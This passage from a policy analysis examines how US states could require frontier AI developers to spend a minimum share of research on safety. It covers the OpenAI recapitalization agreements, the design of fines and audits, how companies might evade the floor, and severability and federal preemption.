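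- The company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists many of the same commitments. Neither Delaware nor California obtained a minimum safety share. The closest provision is in California's agreement, which requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. The board could arguably use this power to demand computing power for safety research, but nearly all its members also sit on the company's board.

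California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". The agreement sets no fine for a breach, though either side can take a dispute to a state court in San Francisco. The first year's results were mixed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public. The safety committee's chair testified that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had met no resistance. But the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI also had until late October to name a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and by September it had not yet done so.

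Two states thus gained influence over OpenAI's safety decisions without passing a law, because a charity controlled the company and needed their cooperation. No charity controls Google or Meta, so an attorney general would need another source of leverage over them.

A lawsuit can produce a spending floor. After Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, it agreed in 2016 to invest $2 billion over ten years in electric-vehicle charging and related projects, including $800 million in California. Bonta could seek a similar commitment to safety research in his current case against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, but it would bind only OpenAI.

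### A penalty larger than the saving

SB 53's maximum fine is about 0.14% of the $700 million that the hypothetical developer would save each year by ignoring the floor. The actual fine could be lower, because the amount depends on how serious the violation is (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

California has considered much larger penalties. An earlier version of SB 53 had a $10 million maximum, according to the California State Assembly. The vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power involved for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, the maximum fines would be $100 million and then $300 million. Even these would be less than the $700 million shortfall, because they depend on the cost of one model, not on how much the company failed to spend.

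A better penalty would have two parts. The developer would first have to make up the missing research in the following year, on top of that year's 10%. It would also pay a fine equal to a set fraction of the shortfall. To deter a company that cares only about money, the expected cost of being caught must at least match the saving. If *q* is the chance that the state detects the shortfall, the fine must be at least 1/*q* − 1 times the shortfall:

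| Chance of detection | Smallest fine that deters | Fine on a $700 million shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% of the shortfall | $78 million |
| 75% | 33% | $233 million |
| 50% | 100% | $700 million |
| 25% | 300% | $2.1 billion |

These figures are minimums, because a developer in a close race might value a year's delay in its safety spending. A fine of 100% of the shortfall would be a sensible starting point if the state expected to catch at least half of all violations. The fine could be lower if better audits caught more of them. The state could require the make-up spending without the fine when there is an honest dispute over whether a project counts as safety research.

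The Eighth Amendment bans excessive fines, and *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) confirmed that the ban applies to states. Courts ask whether a fine is grossly disproportionate to the offence. A fine that scales with the shortfall is easier to defend than a large fixed sum, though a developer fined 300% of the shortfall would have a serious argument that the fine is excessive.

### Who would check the share?

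The audit needs an accountant and someone who understands AI research, because the accounts alone cannot show whether a project's main purpose was safety.

States could start with Illinois's audit rules. According to Levi and colleagues, these require auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in frontier safety. But DLA Piper (2026) finds no explicit right for any Illinois agency to obtain an unredacted audit report, so the state may not see everything the auditors find. A law with a spending floor should give the attorney general that right, because redactions could hide the projects in dispute.

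Qualified auditors may be scarce at first. One draft of SB 53 delayed its audit requirement until 2030 to let the auditing industry grow, according to the California State Assembly. A state that wanted a floor sooner could employ its own examiners and charge developers for the cost.

In its federal blueprint, ARI proposes to keep private auditors independent by having developers pay fees through a fund run by the regulator, capping the share of revenue an auditor can earn from any one developer, and rotating auditors. ARI would also base developers' reports on measures that an outsider can check, such as shares of computing power, and use developers' own estimates only as a supplement. It proposes these rules for reports on how far AI has automated research, but they would work equally well for a safety share.

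A state could require a developer to keep:

- ledgers that assign each research expense to a numbered project
- payroll and time records for researchers who work on more than one project
- logs showing which project used which chips, and for how long
- contracts and invoices for cloud computing, data and outside research
- a short statement of each project's purpose, written before the work starts

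The last item does the most to prevent relabelling. A manager who has to state a project's purpose in January cannot easily reclassify it as safety research in December if the company finds that it is below the 10% floor.

The auditor could check a random sample of projects rather than every one. Suppose the developer claims $1 billion of safety research, and the auditor samples $200 million of it and rejects $30 million. If the rest is similar, about $850 million qualifies, so the true safety share is 8.5% rather than the claimed 10%, and the shortfall is $150 million. The developer should be able to respond with a fuller review, since the sample may not be representative.

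The state must also let a developer contest a demand for records before punishing it for refusing. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to object first. Developers would object less often if the state kept their records confidential. Illinois changed its public-records law to protect some information that developers file, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

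### How developers might respond

The cheapest way for a developer to meet the floor is to relabel existing research as safety research. Besides checking individual projects, the state could require each developer to classify its previous two years of research under the same rules. If the safety share jumped from 3% to 10% while the same teams did the same work, the auditor would know to check for relabelling.

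Under a floor on local research, a developer could also move research to another state. If it moved $1 billion of capability research from California to Nevada, its required safety spending would fall from $400 million to $300 million, no more than it already spends. Moving that much work to save $100 million a year might not be worthwhile if researchers refused to go, but the developer could hire new researchers elsewhere instead. California's agreement with OpenAI would not prevent this. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before moving its headquarters out of the state, but that requirement does not mention research teams.

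If a state makes the floor a condition of sale, a developer has a reason to withhold its models there. Suppose the hypothetical developer earns $30 billion a year from customers spread evenly across the United States, and keeps 40 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving them. California, with 12% of the population, would bring in about $1.4 billion after those costs, so the developer would do better to stay and spend the $700 million than to leave. Illinois, with about 4%, would bring in only $480 million, so the developer would lose less by leaving. But if the developer were already meeting the same floor in California, Illinois could adopt it at no extra cost to the developer. Smaller states would therefore do better to copy a large state's floor than to go first.

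Companies sometimes leave a market over a law like this. In 2023, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid paying publishers.

Developers might also promise less, because SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI published a separate "Frontier Governance Framework" in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules. The group considers it narrower and weaker than OpenAI's older safety policy. For example, it lacks that policy's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities.

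### If a court or Congress removes part of the law

California courts give weight to severability clauses, but they also ask whether the remaining text makes sense and can work alone, and whether the legislature would have wanted it. The legislature could answer the last question in advance by stating that it would have enacted the duty to spend even without the yearly account and the audit.

A state could also write a fallback into its law. California might apply the 10% to the whole research budget of any developer that sells there, and provide that if a court blocks this rule, the 10% applies only to research done in California. In the example, losing in court would then reduce the extra safety spending from $700 million to $100 million a year.

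A separate clause should deal with changes in federal law. Illinois already has a procedure for this, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A state agency lists federal rules that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and a developer can satisfy a state duty by following the matching listed rule. Under a similar test in ARI's blueprint, following federal law satisfies a state requirement only if the federal duty covers the same conduct and protects the public at least as well.

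For a research floor, the clause should base the comparison on what counts as safety research as well as on the percentage. A federal 10% floor that included research on bias could require much less work on catastrophic risk than California's 10% floor. If Congress set a 5% floor with the same definition as California's, California could count that spending towards its own floor and require only the remaining 5%.

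The clause should suspend the floor only when a federal statute or a final court judgment requires it, not in response to an executive order or a threat to withhold grants. It should also restore the floor if the federal law expires or a court strikes it down. The Supreme Court held in *Tua v. Carriere* (1886) that a state insolvency law came back into force when Congress repealed the federal bankruptcy act that had suspended it. An express clause would make the same outcome more certain for a research floor and let developers plan for it.
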